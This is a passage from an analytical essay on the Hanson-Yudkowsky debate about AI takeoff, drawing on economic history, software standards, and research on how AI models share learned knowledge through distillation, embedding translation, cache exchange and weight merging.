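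Too much separation is also harmful, because groups with too few links keep their different ideas but never combine them. The simulated populations did best with an intermediate number of connections, and the best number depended on the size of the population. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, also conclude that knowledge accumulates fastest when a population is moderately fragmented. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes hunter-gatherer camps that exchange knowledge only occasionally. Researchers recorded 32 medicinal plants used by the BaYaka of central Africa, and no individual knew all of them.

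In one experiment, having more people to learn from hindered improvement even though the task didn't require combining discoveries. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Over successive rounds, the planes flew farther only in the chains with one predecessor. Those planes improved no more than the planes of people working alone, so the experiment is poor evidence that even one example helped. People with more examples had better planes available to copy but didn't benefit from them, perhaps because they couldn't keep so many in mind. An AI with a much larger working memory might not have this difficulty.

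These findings weaken the case against an isolated AI project. If every other developer copies the current leader, their shared pool of knowledge may contain far less variety than its size suggests, and a project that pursues its own approach may find something the others have stopped looking for. To build on that discovery fully, the project still needs access to what the others know. A sealed project lacks this access, whereas a one-way project is the only participant able to combine its own work with everyone else's. The experiments therefore give some support to Yudkowsky's one-way system and very little to a sealed one.

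They also suggest that the many developers Hanson pictures would have an advantage over a single giant laboratory. Separate firms with imperfect access to each other's work may preserve more variety than one organization in which everybody adopts the same method. In the simulations in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, better-connected groups became more skilled but practised fewer things.

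### Regions and countries in contact

National economies differ from Tasmania in that people, goods and publications cross their borders. Kremer noted that Belgium had far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was much richer, because it had the skills and institutions to apply what others had invented. Jones made the same point about Luxembourg and Singapore. The point holds even if technology takes a long time to spread, provided it eventually does.

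A country that adopts other countries' technology after a constant delay grows as fast as they do and stays a fixed number of years behind. At 2% growth a year, a delay of 50 years would leave it with about 37% of the leaders' income. Poor countries can therefore remain much poorer without the gap widening. The same arithmetic limits an AI leader's advantage to the progress it makes during the diffusion lag.

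The population figures Kremer collected allow a rough comparison between regions that were in contact and regions that were not. Between 200 BC and 1975, the population grew 24-fold in Europe, 20-fold in China and 25-fold in India. China grew the least, even though it started with the most people. Under Kremer's simple model, it would have pulled steadily away from the others if each region had relied only on its own inventions. The Old World and Australia, which had no contact with each other, ended up with population densities that differed by a factor of nearly 190.

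The comparison is imperfect because Europe, China and India started with broadly similar populations, and because wars and epidemics changed those populations for reasons unrelated to technology. Population also understates the largest divergence between them. Europe's population slightly more than doubled in the nineteenth century while China's and India's grew by around half, but Europe moved further ahead in wealth and military power than these figures suggest. Contact prevented a gap as large as Australia's, but it didn't stop the first industrial countries from dominating much of the world for a century or more.

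Contact may bring new technology to a place through immigration, as the case of ancient Britain suggests. Rising seas separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, and it fell behind. Farming reached it around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, both brought by immigrants, according to Kremer. Britain's catching up therefore doesn't show that its earlier inhabitants learned these technologies. Similarly, rivals could bring their methods into a lagging AI project's market without helping the project catch up.

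### Farming, industry and the chimpanzees

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about larger comparisons. Hanson counted perhaps four times when growth suddenly became much faster, with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. He asked how much of the gain from such a change goes to whoever makes it first.

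Hanson thought the winner's share had fallen over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry produced much smaller differences between the most successful competitors and the rest. He attributed the decline mainly to information becoming "much leakier", partly because competitors increasingly shared standards and so could use what leaked. He expected the next transition to resemble those to farming and industry, and to happen worldwide.

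The pattern broadly holds, but Hanson did not measure leakiness, and his own list of factors includes other explanations. One is interdependence. An industrial country that buys cotton and sells cloth makes its suppliers and customers richer too, even if they never learn how its machines work. Another is the number of niches, since competitors can all survive if each is best at something different. There are too few transitions to tell which factor mattered most. Farming also looks less evenly shared if one compares peoples instead of regions, since Hanson wrote in the same exchange that farmers had displaced hunters.

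Hanson used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as an example of a small team whose tools failed to give it overwhelming power. Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two previous cases in which something had taken over the world. He said that neither case was farming or industry, and that one was the human brain. He attributed the brain's success to three factors: how differently the competitors were designed, how quickly each one's output became an input to its next round, and how much earlier gains helped to win later ones.

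There is a simpler reason why chimpanzees didn't keep up. Humans and chimpanzees don't interbreed, so a gene that improved human brains could not spread to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also couldn't pick up human discoveries by watching, because using most of them takes something like a human brain. Hunters who met farmers faced neither obstacle, since they had the same kind of brain and could, in principle, learn to plant crops. Countries can learn from one another in the same way, and books and trade make it easier.

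Hanson accepted that this comparison could prove him wrong. He wrote that he expected a worldwide jump unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be closer to the barrier between humans and chimpanzees than to those of the farming and industrial eras. So the two men drew on different precedents partly because they expected different barriers. The economic record favours Hanson if one AI can use another's discoveries about as easily as one country can use another's. But if each AI's improvements are in a form that only it can use, the split between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide than nations are.

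Yudkowsky objected more generally to forecasting from such a series, because he distrusted extending any trend past a change in its cause. His example was Moore's law. Human engineers produced that trend, so there is little reason to expect the same rate once the engineers are machines that think a million times faster. By the same reasoning, if information leaked out of farming villages and textile mills because people could watch, talk and change employers, it might not leak from software that does none of these things. Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

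The chimpanzee comparison shows that a group can fall permanently behind when improvements can't reach it, but not that a lone individual can pull ahead of everyone else. No single early human outpaced the rest of the species. Useful genes spread among humans by interbreeding and useful techniques by imitation, so the population advanced together, while neither reached chimpanzees.

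## What the history of software shows

Hanson expected AI projects to find it fairly easy to use one another's work, because of the way new technologies mature. He explained why in "Shared AI Wins", a December 2008 post included in his collected debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had pointed out that AI developers could not buy a standard database of knowledge and plug it in. The designs he saw at conferences had so little in common that he found it hard to imagine any two of them exchanging what they had learned.

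Hanson took this variety as a sign of immaturity. A new technology, he wrote, first appears in a "dizzying variety of styles", and the versions that people have only imagined vary the most. By building and using some of them, people slowly learn which work better. Popularity gives some versions a further advantage, and the industry settles on them. Competitors then make small variations on the accepted design, and anyone who sticks with an odd one tends to end up on the margins. His examples of forgotten alternatives included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. He expected AI to go the same way once it became a commercial business, because companies try much harder than researchers to match standards and reuse each other's work. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, points out that AI developers have since largely settled on one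 design, a neural network called the transformer.

In the rest of the post, Hanson wrote that he thought a human-level AI would need a huge amount of accumulated, detailed content as well as a good structure, just as a cell, an ecosystem or a developed economy does. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect such an AI to result from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He therefore thought that loners who start from scratch would rarely beat established groups whose members can share improvements. Yudkowsky asked whether raw data isn't what a human baby gets. Hanson replied that a baby inherits a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then teach it the rest. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some built-in guidance of this kind, but he expected it to need much less.

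This counts against sealed projects but not against one-way projects, which can use every shared standard and component.

### Why standards win, and who controls them

Economists call the benefit of being popular a network effect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) described three sources of it. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, a popular computer attracts more software, and a popular car is easier to get repaired. The benefit depends on how many people use compatible products, whoever makes them. Customers will also pay more for a product they expect to dominate, which helps it to dominate.

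Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. Suppose one firm has 90 customers, its rival has 10, and each customer's benefit is the square root of the network's size. If the firms make their products compatible, all the customers join a network of 100. The benefit rises from 9.5 to 10 for each of the large firm's customers and from 3.2 to 10 for each of the small firm's, so the large firm gives up its main advantage for very little gain.

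So an industry can converge on a standard without sharing it. One company may own the standard and have good reason to keep others out, and network effects then help that company pull ahead. Hanson himself lists network effects among the factors that widen the gap between competitors.

With network effects, chance can also decide which technology wins. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two new technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer who arrive in random order. Suppose the first type values A at 10 and B at 8, the second type has the opposite preference, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first everyone buys the technology they prefer. But if B happens to get more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer A do better with B, and nobody buys A again. With these numbers, it takes about 440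 purchases on average for one technology or the other to get that far ahead. Economists call this lock-in. The winner may not be the technology that would have been better in the long run, and small incentives won't dislodge it.

Lock-in is an objection to Hanson because, if most AI developers were stuck with a poor design, a lone project with a better one might gain more from the design than it lost by leaving the shared pool of knowledge. Researchers dispute how often lock-in preserves something clearly worse. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, supposedly inferior to the later Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that it is. The ergonomics studies they cite found that typing was about 2% to 6% faster on Dvorak. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that QWERTY was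 a deliberate and efficient design. An advantage of a few percent would be far too small to make up for isolating an AI project from the rest of the world.

Railways are a better example of people accepting a standard they didn't want. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* reports that new lines nearly always adopted the track width of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured another. A common gauge lets one company's trains run on another's track, but it doesn't give the second company the knowledge to build a faster locomotive. Two AI systems could likewise exchange messages in a standard format without sharing what makes each of them good.

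### Engelbart's tools

Hanson's imaginary firm UberTool planned to use its tools to improve one another. A better text editor helps programmers write a better compiler (the software that turns their code into a working program), and the better compiler helps them improve the editor. When such cycles are short and each tool helps the next a lot, a whole set of tools can improve very quickly. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement and wrote that such storms usually run out soon.

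He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team invented the mouse and developed a working hypertext system. In 1968 he demonstrated these, along with video conferencing, to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

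Years before almost anyone else, Engelbart understood what computers would be good for, but Hanson concluded that such insights are not enough. His team's tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that letting Engelbart travel forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

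Engelbart's case is good evidence that a head start in ideas may come to nothing, but it is a weak test of a secretive project. UberTool was going to hide its main advances, whereas Engelbart showed his to a large audience. Because his team lost its funding, we also can't know how far it would have got. And the cycle was weak, because a mouse makes a researcher's work easier without making the researcher cleverer. Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure in a similar way.

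### Cyc's store of common sense

Hanson's favourite example of shared content in AI was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, so his staff began writing down common sense by hand. To record that Bob is an engineer, for example, they would link an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers through a relation meaning "works as". A separate program, the inference engine, then combined such facts into long logical proofs.

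Cycorp claims that its Cyc knowledge base contains 25 million statements and 40,000 kinds of relation, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By 2017, building it had taken well over a thousand person-years.

Hanson thought Cyc's size and scope were "truly spectacular". He allowed that some other design might work better. Even then, he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own form, if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge to import. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a meaningless string of characters and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but he thought the rest of its apparent knowledge was in the minds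 of people reading the English labels.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. It still seems to have customers, who can check its reasoning step by step, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that machine learning has surpassed it at almost everything and that the leading systems don't need its contents. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might contain too little information or store it in the wrong format.

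Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against hand-written knowledge than against shared knowledge. Hanson also wrote in 2008 that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and today's language models do so by training on huge amounts of human writing. But each model does its own learning from that writing, which is closer to Yudkowsky's expectation that developers would start with standard examples and have each system redo the learning. A one-way project can also train on this writing.

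Lenat's team also skipped a step in Hanson's account of how standards form. They chose Cyc's format for knowledge before any successful AI had shown which formats worked. The designers of computer networks made a similar mistake on a much larger scale.

### The network standard that lost

In the 1970s, engineers in several countries were working out how computers on different networks could exchange data. Vint Cerf chaired an international group that agreed on a method in 1975, but the international telephone standards body rejected it as risky and untested. Cerf gave up on the committees and joined ARPA, the American defence research agency, where he and Robert Kahn directed a small community of contractors in developing the internet's protocols, TCP/IP. Many of the group's other members joined a rival effort, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which began in 1977. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*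 describes both efforts.

OSI had far more support, including from computer manufacturers, telephone companies and European governments. In 1985 the US Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, accepted advice to switch to OSI. The Commerce Department then ordered federal agencies to use OSI in all the computers they bought after August 1990. By then engineers were losing patience. At a European meeting in 1989, one of OSI's own advocates got a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?". The US government dropped its requirement in May 1995 with NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995). Observers cited by Tech Monitor said agencies had never unwrapped most of the OSI technology they bought under the rules.

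OSI's planners let anyone with an interest take part, so the committee had to deal with every disagreement. When computer and telephone engineers couldn't agree on how to send data, the committee included both methods, which made the standard larger and more complicated. Companies also had to buy OSI's specifications on paper, one copy at a time, while TCP/IP was free and ARPA had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems. The network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a mailing-list comment on the IEEE Spectrum article, gave more weight to TCP/IP's head start, since people join a network to reach those already on it.

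Networking converged on one standard, TCP/IP, as Hanson's account predicts, and its rival, OSI, almost disappeared. But TCP/IP came from a small group working apart from the main international effort. The larger knowledge pool lost if we count official supporters, but it probably won if we count people who could use one another's work, because TCP/IP had working software and OSI mostly had documents. Cerf and Kahn's group beat a much bigger coalition by giving its work away, so it didn't end up with a private lead.

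The internet then became locked in to its existing protocols. In 1992 several of its leaders recommended borrowing some of OSI's protocols to overcome limits on the number of addresses. Hundreds of engineers protested and removed those leaders. The engineers defined their own replacement in 1996, but by 2013 it carried only about 1% of traffic. People who share a standard may be slow to take up an improvement, even when they know about the problem.

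### Google's head start with MapReduce

TCP/IP's developers meant it for general use from the beginning, but Google developed MapReduce for its own use. MapReduce spreads a calculation over thousands of ordinary computers. To count how often each word appears on the web, for example, each machine counts the words in its share of the pages (the "map" step), and other machines add up the counts for each word (the "reduce" step). The software divides up the work and repeats any part that a broken machine fails to finish, so programmers don't have to manage this themselves.

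Google's engineers wrote the first version of MapReduce, a system for processing data across many computers, in early 2003. Two of them, Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, described the design in a conference paper in December 2004, but Google did not release the code. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, who were building a free search engine, wrote their own version from the published description. In 2006, their version became part of Hadoop, an open-source project. Yahoo, then one of Google's main competitors in search, put engineers and money into Hadoop and by early 2008 was using it to build its search index.

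Google therefore had the method to itself for about three years before there was a public version, and for about five before a large competitor relied on one. Competitors had then caught up, and MapReduce no longer gave Google an advantage. But Google had spent those years building other systems, and in 2014 it announced that it had largely stopped using MapReduce internally.

This only partly supports Hanson's argument. Outsiders rebuilt an important system from one good description, without seeing any of its code, which suggests that ideas are hard to contain once they are out. But Google chose to publish that description, so this was not a leak, and nobody knows how long its competitors would have taken without it.

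### Shared components and private products

Software that anyone may use and modify, like Hadoop, is called open source. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) made the best-known estimate of its value in *The Value of Open Source Software*. They estimate that rewriting the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to rewrite every package it uses, the estimated cost would be $8.8 trillion, with a range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because so many companies use the same code, much as many factories can use Romer's disk-drive design.

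The $8.8 trillion overstates what companies would lose without open-source software, because few of them would write everything themselves. They would buy products from a supplier, share the cost with others or do without. The first figure is too low. It is based on the number of lines of code, which *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) objects leaves out maintenance and all the non-technical work. The same paper points out that nobody tracks use very well. The blog post *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software* notes that the research was sponsored by the Linux Foundation, which exists to promote open-source software.

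Even if its totals are far too high, *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) also found that about 3,000 programmers, or 5% of the developers, produced over 90% of the value. Millions of people benefit from this pool of shared software, but very few add much to it. So the number of people using a shared technology is a poor guide to how fast it will improve, and a company that hired a few thousand of the right people could match the pool's most productive contributors.

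Companies can also take from the pool without giving anything back. A company that keeps a private fork, its own modified copy of a shared program, is a small one-way system. Its changes stay private, but its programmers have to fit them again into each new version the community releases. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations that measured this work. On average, an organisation kept 86 private forks, and each took about 60 hours of work per release. For organisations with more than 5,000 employees, the total came to 11,152 hours, or roughly six people working for a year.

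The Linux Foundation presents this as a reason to contribute changes to the community instead. But six people is very few for an organisation of that size, and 45% of respondents keep private forks when they need to modify a program. At least in ordinary software, keeping some changes private while staying compatible with the shared version seems manageable. It would take more work if the private version differed more from the shared one, or if new releases came much faster.

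Free components also leave plenty of room for private profit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, points out that someone still has to choose open-source code, adapt it, check it and keep it working. It cites the economist David Teece's argument that a firm that is easy to imitate can survive if it has other things customers need, such as distribution and service. Google could let its competitors copy MapReduce because they still didn't have its search engine, data centres or users.

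Software components therefore spread much more widely than finished systems or the money those systems earn. Hanson's argument is strongest for the components, because a project that refused to use other people's work would have an enormous amount to rebuild. It is weaker for a company that uses all of them and adds something of its own, because it only has to stay ahead in the part it keeps private. *The Customer Is the Builder* asks whether coding agents will make adapting and checking open-source code so cheap that customers stop paying for some finished products. The same agents could also shorten the time competitors need to rebuild a private system from a published description, a task that took Hadoop's developers more than a year.

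## Whether one AI can use what another has learned

The second of the five premises, that AI systems can pool what they learn, requires more than shared code. Programmers can copy a software component and run it the same day, but much of what a modern AI can do comes from what it learned in training.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, doubted that one AI could use what another had learned. He imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so that their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". This would happen even if both AIs ran identical source code. They could look at the same apple at the same moment to work out which concept they had in common, and so begin to build a shared language. But trading knowledge directly would still be difficult without a language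 designed for that purpose, and more so if the AIs had different architectures.

He thought improvements to code would face the same barrier. An AI can change its own source code more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different source code. General algorithms would be easier to sell, though he noted that only a few had ever caught on across the field. AIs that understood such algorithms well enough to trade them could also do AI research, and he doubted that any would reach that level before a takeoff began.

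Yudkowsky's exception for AIs of the same design applied to those whose designers had built them to share what they learned within a "code-clade", a family of systems with the same code. Outside such families, he expected sharing to become harder before it became easier as AIs grew more sophisticated. He also thought that cheaper computing would make it easier to hand over the data and let each system learn from it.

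On the same day, Hanson (2008), in *Test Near, Apply Far*, urged people to test new theories on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky replied that his claim about sharing passed this test, because anyone could see how little learned content the AI programs of 2008 exchanged. Today's AI offers a better test, because models can now exchange what they have learned through text and code, distillation, translated embeddings, internal states and merged weights. These channels are listed roughly in order of how much the two systems must have in common, starting with the least.

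### Text and code

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model can read a finding that another wrote, whoever built them, as long as both handle the same human language. They learned that language from human writing, so nobody had to design one for them. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of communication between AI agents, describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes a plan, another criticises it and a third turns it into code, all through text messages that people can also read.

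The text a model writes leaves out part of the computation that produced it. To produce each token, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then chooses one, so the message doesn't show which alternatives came close. Liu estimates that one token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the list of numbers behind it takes more than 40,000 bits to store. This comparison exaggerates the loss, since much of that storage may hold nothing useful, and a message of a thousand tokens can convey up to about 16,000 bits. But a message of reasonable length will still leave out some doubts, alternatives and details.

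Reading a message also doesn't change the receiving model's weights. The model can use the information while the message is in its context, and can save notes to reread later. This works well for facts and instructions but less well for skills, because a written description of how to recognise a faulty weld is a poor substitute for training on thousands of welds.

Code can transfer a procedure exactly if the receiving system's design is compatible. Compatibility is much easier to achieve than it was in 2008, because most developers now build transformers. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that a real improvement to the transformer would help with speech recognition, language modelling and several kinds of image processing. The barrier Yudkowsky saw to trading code improvements depended largely on systems having different designs, so it has mostly disappeared for transformers.

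### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer gives the teacher many prompts, collects its answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student gives similar answers. This change lasts, unlike the effect of reading a message.

The student can learn more from each example if the developer also has the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The ship sailed into the", and the teacher gives "harbour" a probability of 70%, "port" 20% and "spoon" almost nothing. An ordinary document contains only the word its author chose, but the student can learn from the probabilities that "port" would also have fit and "spoon" would not.

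The two models can have different architectures, and the student can be much smaller. If the student learns from the teacher's text, the models need only a common language. Learning from the teacher's probabilities is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, and it requires access that the teacher's owner may not give. In either case, the student can learn only what the prompts bring out of the teacher.

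Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* mentioned hobbyists who used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate training examples for versions of LLaMA, a model from Meta. This method is sometimes described as transferring both behaviour and knowledge. A company may not want others to learn from its model this way, but they can do it without access to the model's weights.

Distillation doesn't fully refute Yudkowsky, because the student still has to learn its own representations. But it learns them from another system's answers, which can be far more useful than the raw data. Yudkowsky had expected cheap computing to make such shortcuts less valuable. Computing did become cheaper, but developers used so much more of it that learning from scratch became very expensive. One commenter on the review, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, calculated that the computation used in a single training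 run grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020.

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that distillation can also pass on traits unrelated to the meaning of the teacher's outputs. For example, they gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked only when the teacher and student had the same base model or very closely matched ones.

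This is possible because models with a shared base start with nearly the same weights. Training the student to produce numbers more like the teacher's also moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can bring unrelated traits with them. If the models start from different weights, there is no reason to expect the same training to produce the same trait. Any capable student can therefore learn what the teacher's answers mean, but only one that starts with similar weights also picks up the unrelated traits, much as Yudkowsky's exception for code-clades would suggest.

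### How similar separately trained models are

The channels that bypass text depend on whether models that learned separately organise what they have learned in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they increasingly do, because models that learn from pictures and models that learn from text are both recovering the same underlying structure of the world.

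The researchers compared two models by checking which items each one treats as similar. For every picture in a set, they found its nearest neighbours, the pictures to which the first model gives the most similar lists of numbers. They did the same with the second model and measured the share of neighbours the two had in common. A score of 1 means that the neighbours are always the same. Two models can score well even if their lists use completely different numbers.

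Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training data and objectives. Models that did well on a range of tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched the vision models better, including when the language models had trained only on text.

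They suggest three reasons for this. Every additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer are left for general-purpose models. Larger models are more likely to find the best of those that remain. And neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which makes each one less likely to find its own complicated answer.

However, the best match between a language model and a vision model scored only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also give reasons convergence may be limited. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a system built for one narrow job may do best with a representation that no other system uses. Some of the similarity may also exist because researchers like to build systems that resemble people.

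Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Larger models represent inputs as longer lists of numbers, and on some measures long lists look alike even when they are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

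To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that each one in the first model was paired with a random item in the second, and recalculated the similarity. Only similarity above what shuffling could produce counted as real. The neighbour measure is less vulnerable to chance than most, because two unrelated models score on average

k / (n − 1)

where *k* is the number of neighbours compared and *n* is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 items, that is about 0.01.

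Gröger and colleagues found that most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared after the correction. The models still had the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours differed. Two such models are like sketch maps of a town that put the same buildings next to each other but show different distances and place whole districts differently.

Others question how much even this result shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only under the neighbour measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that the local and global measures compare different things, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical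 critique. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the claim that they converge on an ideal reality.

Yudkowsky expected that as AIs became more sophisticated, sharing what they had learned would at first become harder. But on the neighbour measure, more capable models have become more alike. This is only mild evidence against him, because agreement about neighbours doesn't guarantee that one model can use another's representations. The argument about reality matters little here, since two models could exchange what they have learned even if both were mistaken about the world in the same way.

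### Translating embeddings

A more direct test is to convert one model's representations for use in another. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of something, such as a word or a passage. Search systems use embeddings to find passages with similar meanings, even if they share no words.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built vec2vec, which translates embeddings between models. They trained it on a million embeddings from each of two models, and the two sets had no passages in common. It converts embeddings from either model into a common form, and from there into either model's own form.

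Jha and colleagues trained the translator to meet several conditions. A second network was trained to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator had to make this difficult. Converting an embedding into the common form and back had to return something close to the original, and so did translating it into the other model's form and back. Translation also had to preserve the relationships between passages. When they removed some of these conditions, the translator stopped finding the right matches.

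The test used batches of 8,192 passages, mostly from Wikipedia, that the translator hadn't seen. A translation counted as correct if it was closer to the right passage's embedding than to any other in the batch. For pairs of text models built on different underlying networks, between 82% and 100% of translations were correct, whereas untranslated embeddings almost never matched the right passage.

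In Yudkowsky's apple example, the AIs needed to look at the same apple to start a common language, but vec2vec learned to translate between two models' embeddings without any shared examples. It could match the embeddings because the relationships among passages were similar enough in both models.

But the translations were much less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. For the same kinds of pairs, between 53% and 100% were correct on tweets, and between 1% and 60% on medical records. Translations into CLIP, a model trained partly on images, were correct at most 35% of the time. The method also needs plenty of data. In one pairing, accuracy was 81% when the translator had 50,000 embeddings from one of the two models, but 1% when it had 10,000. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

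Even a perfect translation would pass on only what the first model recorded about a particular passage. The second model wouldn't become better at understanding other passages, and if it had the passage itself, it could make its own embedding. The main danger Jha and colleagues describe is to privacy. For some pairs of models, they recovered information about up to 80% of a sample of company emails from the translated embeddings alone. The translation result is good evidence that separately trained models can represent meanings in related forms, but it doesn't give one AI another's abilities.

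### Exchanging internal states

Two models working on a problem can also exchange some of their intermediate calculations. A transformer processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent every token. It stores some of the results in a key-value cache, which it uses to produce later tokens. This cache holds much more detail about how the model processed a text than a short written summary would.

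Researchers had earlier connected models by stitching, in which the first layers of one network feed into the last layers of another through a small trained connector. Huh and colleagues describe experiments in which this worked for two image networks, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise places. The early layers were easier to interchange than the later ones. In another experiment, a very simple connector was enough to let a language model answer questions about what a vision model had processed.

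Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connected pairs of language models as both read the same question. They kept the weights of both models fixed and trained a separate network, the fuser, on 500,000 examples to translate one model's cache and add it to the other's. Because the models may divide text into different tokens and have different numbers of layers, the system first matches the tokens and then pairs the layers, starting from the last.

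In one set of tests, the receiving model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with about 0.6 billion weights. The other model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is slightly smaller and comes from an earlier generation of the same family. The averages below cover four multiple-choice tests.

| What the receiving model used | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 37.0% |
| Its own additional training | 41.5% |
| Text from the other model | 42.6% |
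| The cache of an identical model | 46.4% |
| The other model's cache | 48.0% |
| The other model's cache in place of its own | 20.7% |

The system therefore scored 5.4 points higher with caches than with text. On one test it also took only 0.45 seconds per question instead of 1.6, because the other model didn't have to write anything.

But most of the improvement didn't come from the other model's knowledge. Connecting the receiver to an identical model, which has learned nothing the receiver hasn't, raised the score by 9.5 of the 11 points. The remaining 1.5 points are a better estimate of what a different model contributed. The comparison with text is also biased towards the caches, because Fu and colleagues trained the fuser but did no equivalent training for the text method.

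In the last row of the table, the translated cache replaced the receiver's own, and the score fell below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The other model's internal states helped when added to the receiver's own, but the receiver couldn't work from them alone.

A larger partner model didn't help much in the main tests. With a model of 4 billion weights, the average rose only to 48.8%, although that model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which may have held it back. In a separate experiment, however, gains generally increased with the other model's size. All the models in these experiments had 14 billion weights or fewer, so the results provide little evidence about how well the largest systems could exchange internal states.

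Fu and colleagues also had to train a fuser for each pair of models. Connecting every model in a group of 20 with every other in both directions would take 380 fusers. They describe this scaling problem as unsolved. A common format would require far fewer translators, since each model would need only one to convert into the format and one to convert out of it. Text is already such a format and requires no extra training.

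Newer methods reduce the training but add other requirements. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) combines two models' caches directly, but the caches must have the same dimensions, and the models it tested divided text into the same tokens. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation to fit one model's final internal states to another's input, and was tested on four models from two families. *Latent-Lens* (2026) reviews methods for identical models as well as methods that use trained adapters for different ones. With one of the methods it reviews, identical models improved their accuracy by up to 14.6% by sharing internal states. The review is further evidence that systems of the same design can share what they have learned more easily.

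These learned channels may not transfer between tasks. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) found no detectable benefit from reusing them on different kinds of task. It describes them as adapters for particular tasks, whereas Yudkowsky's AIs would need a general language.

Another obstacle is that a developer needs access to the internals of both models to connect them. Liu credits the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with making such research practical. Competing companies that keep their weights private can still exchange text, but they can't exchange internal states unless they cooperate. The receiving model's weights also don't change, so it benefits only while it is connected.

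### Merging weights

Merging can pass on lasting abilities without new training examples. In the simplest form of merging, a developer averages each weight in one network with the corresponding weight in another network of the same architecture. The merged network may have some of the abilities of both.

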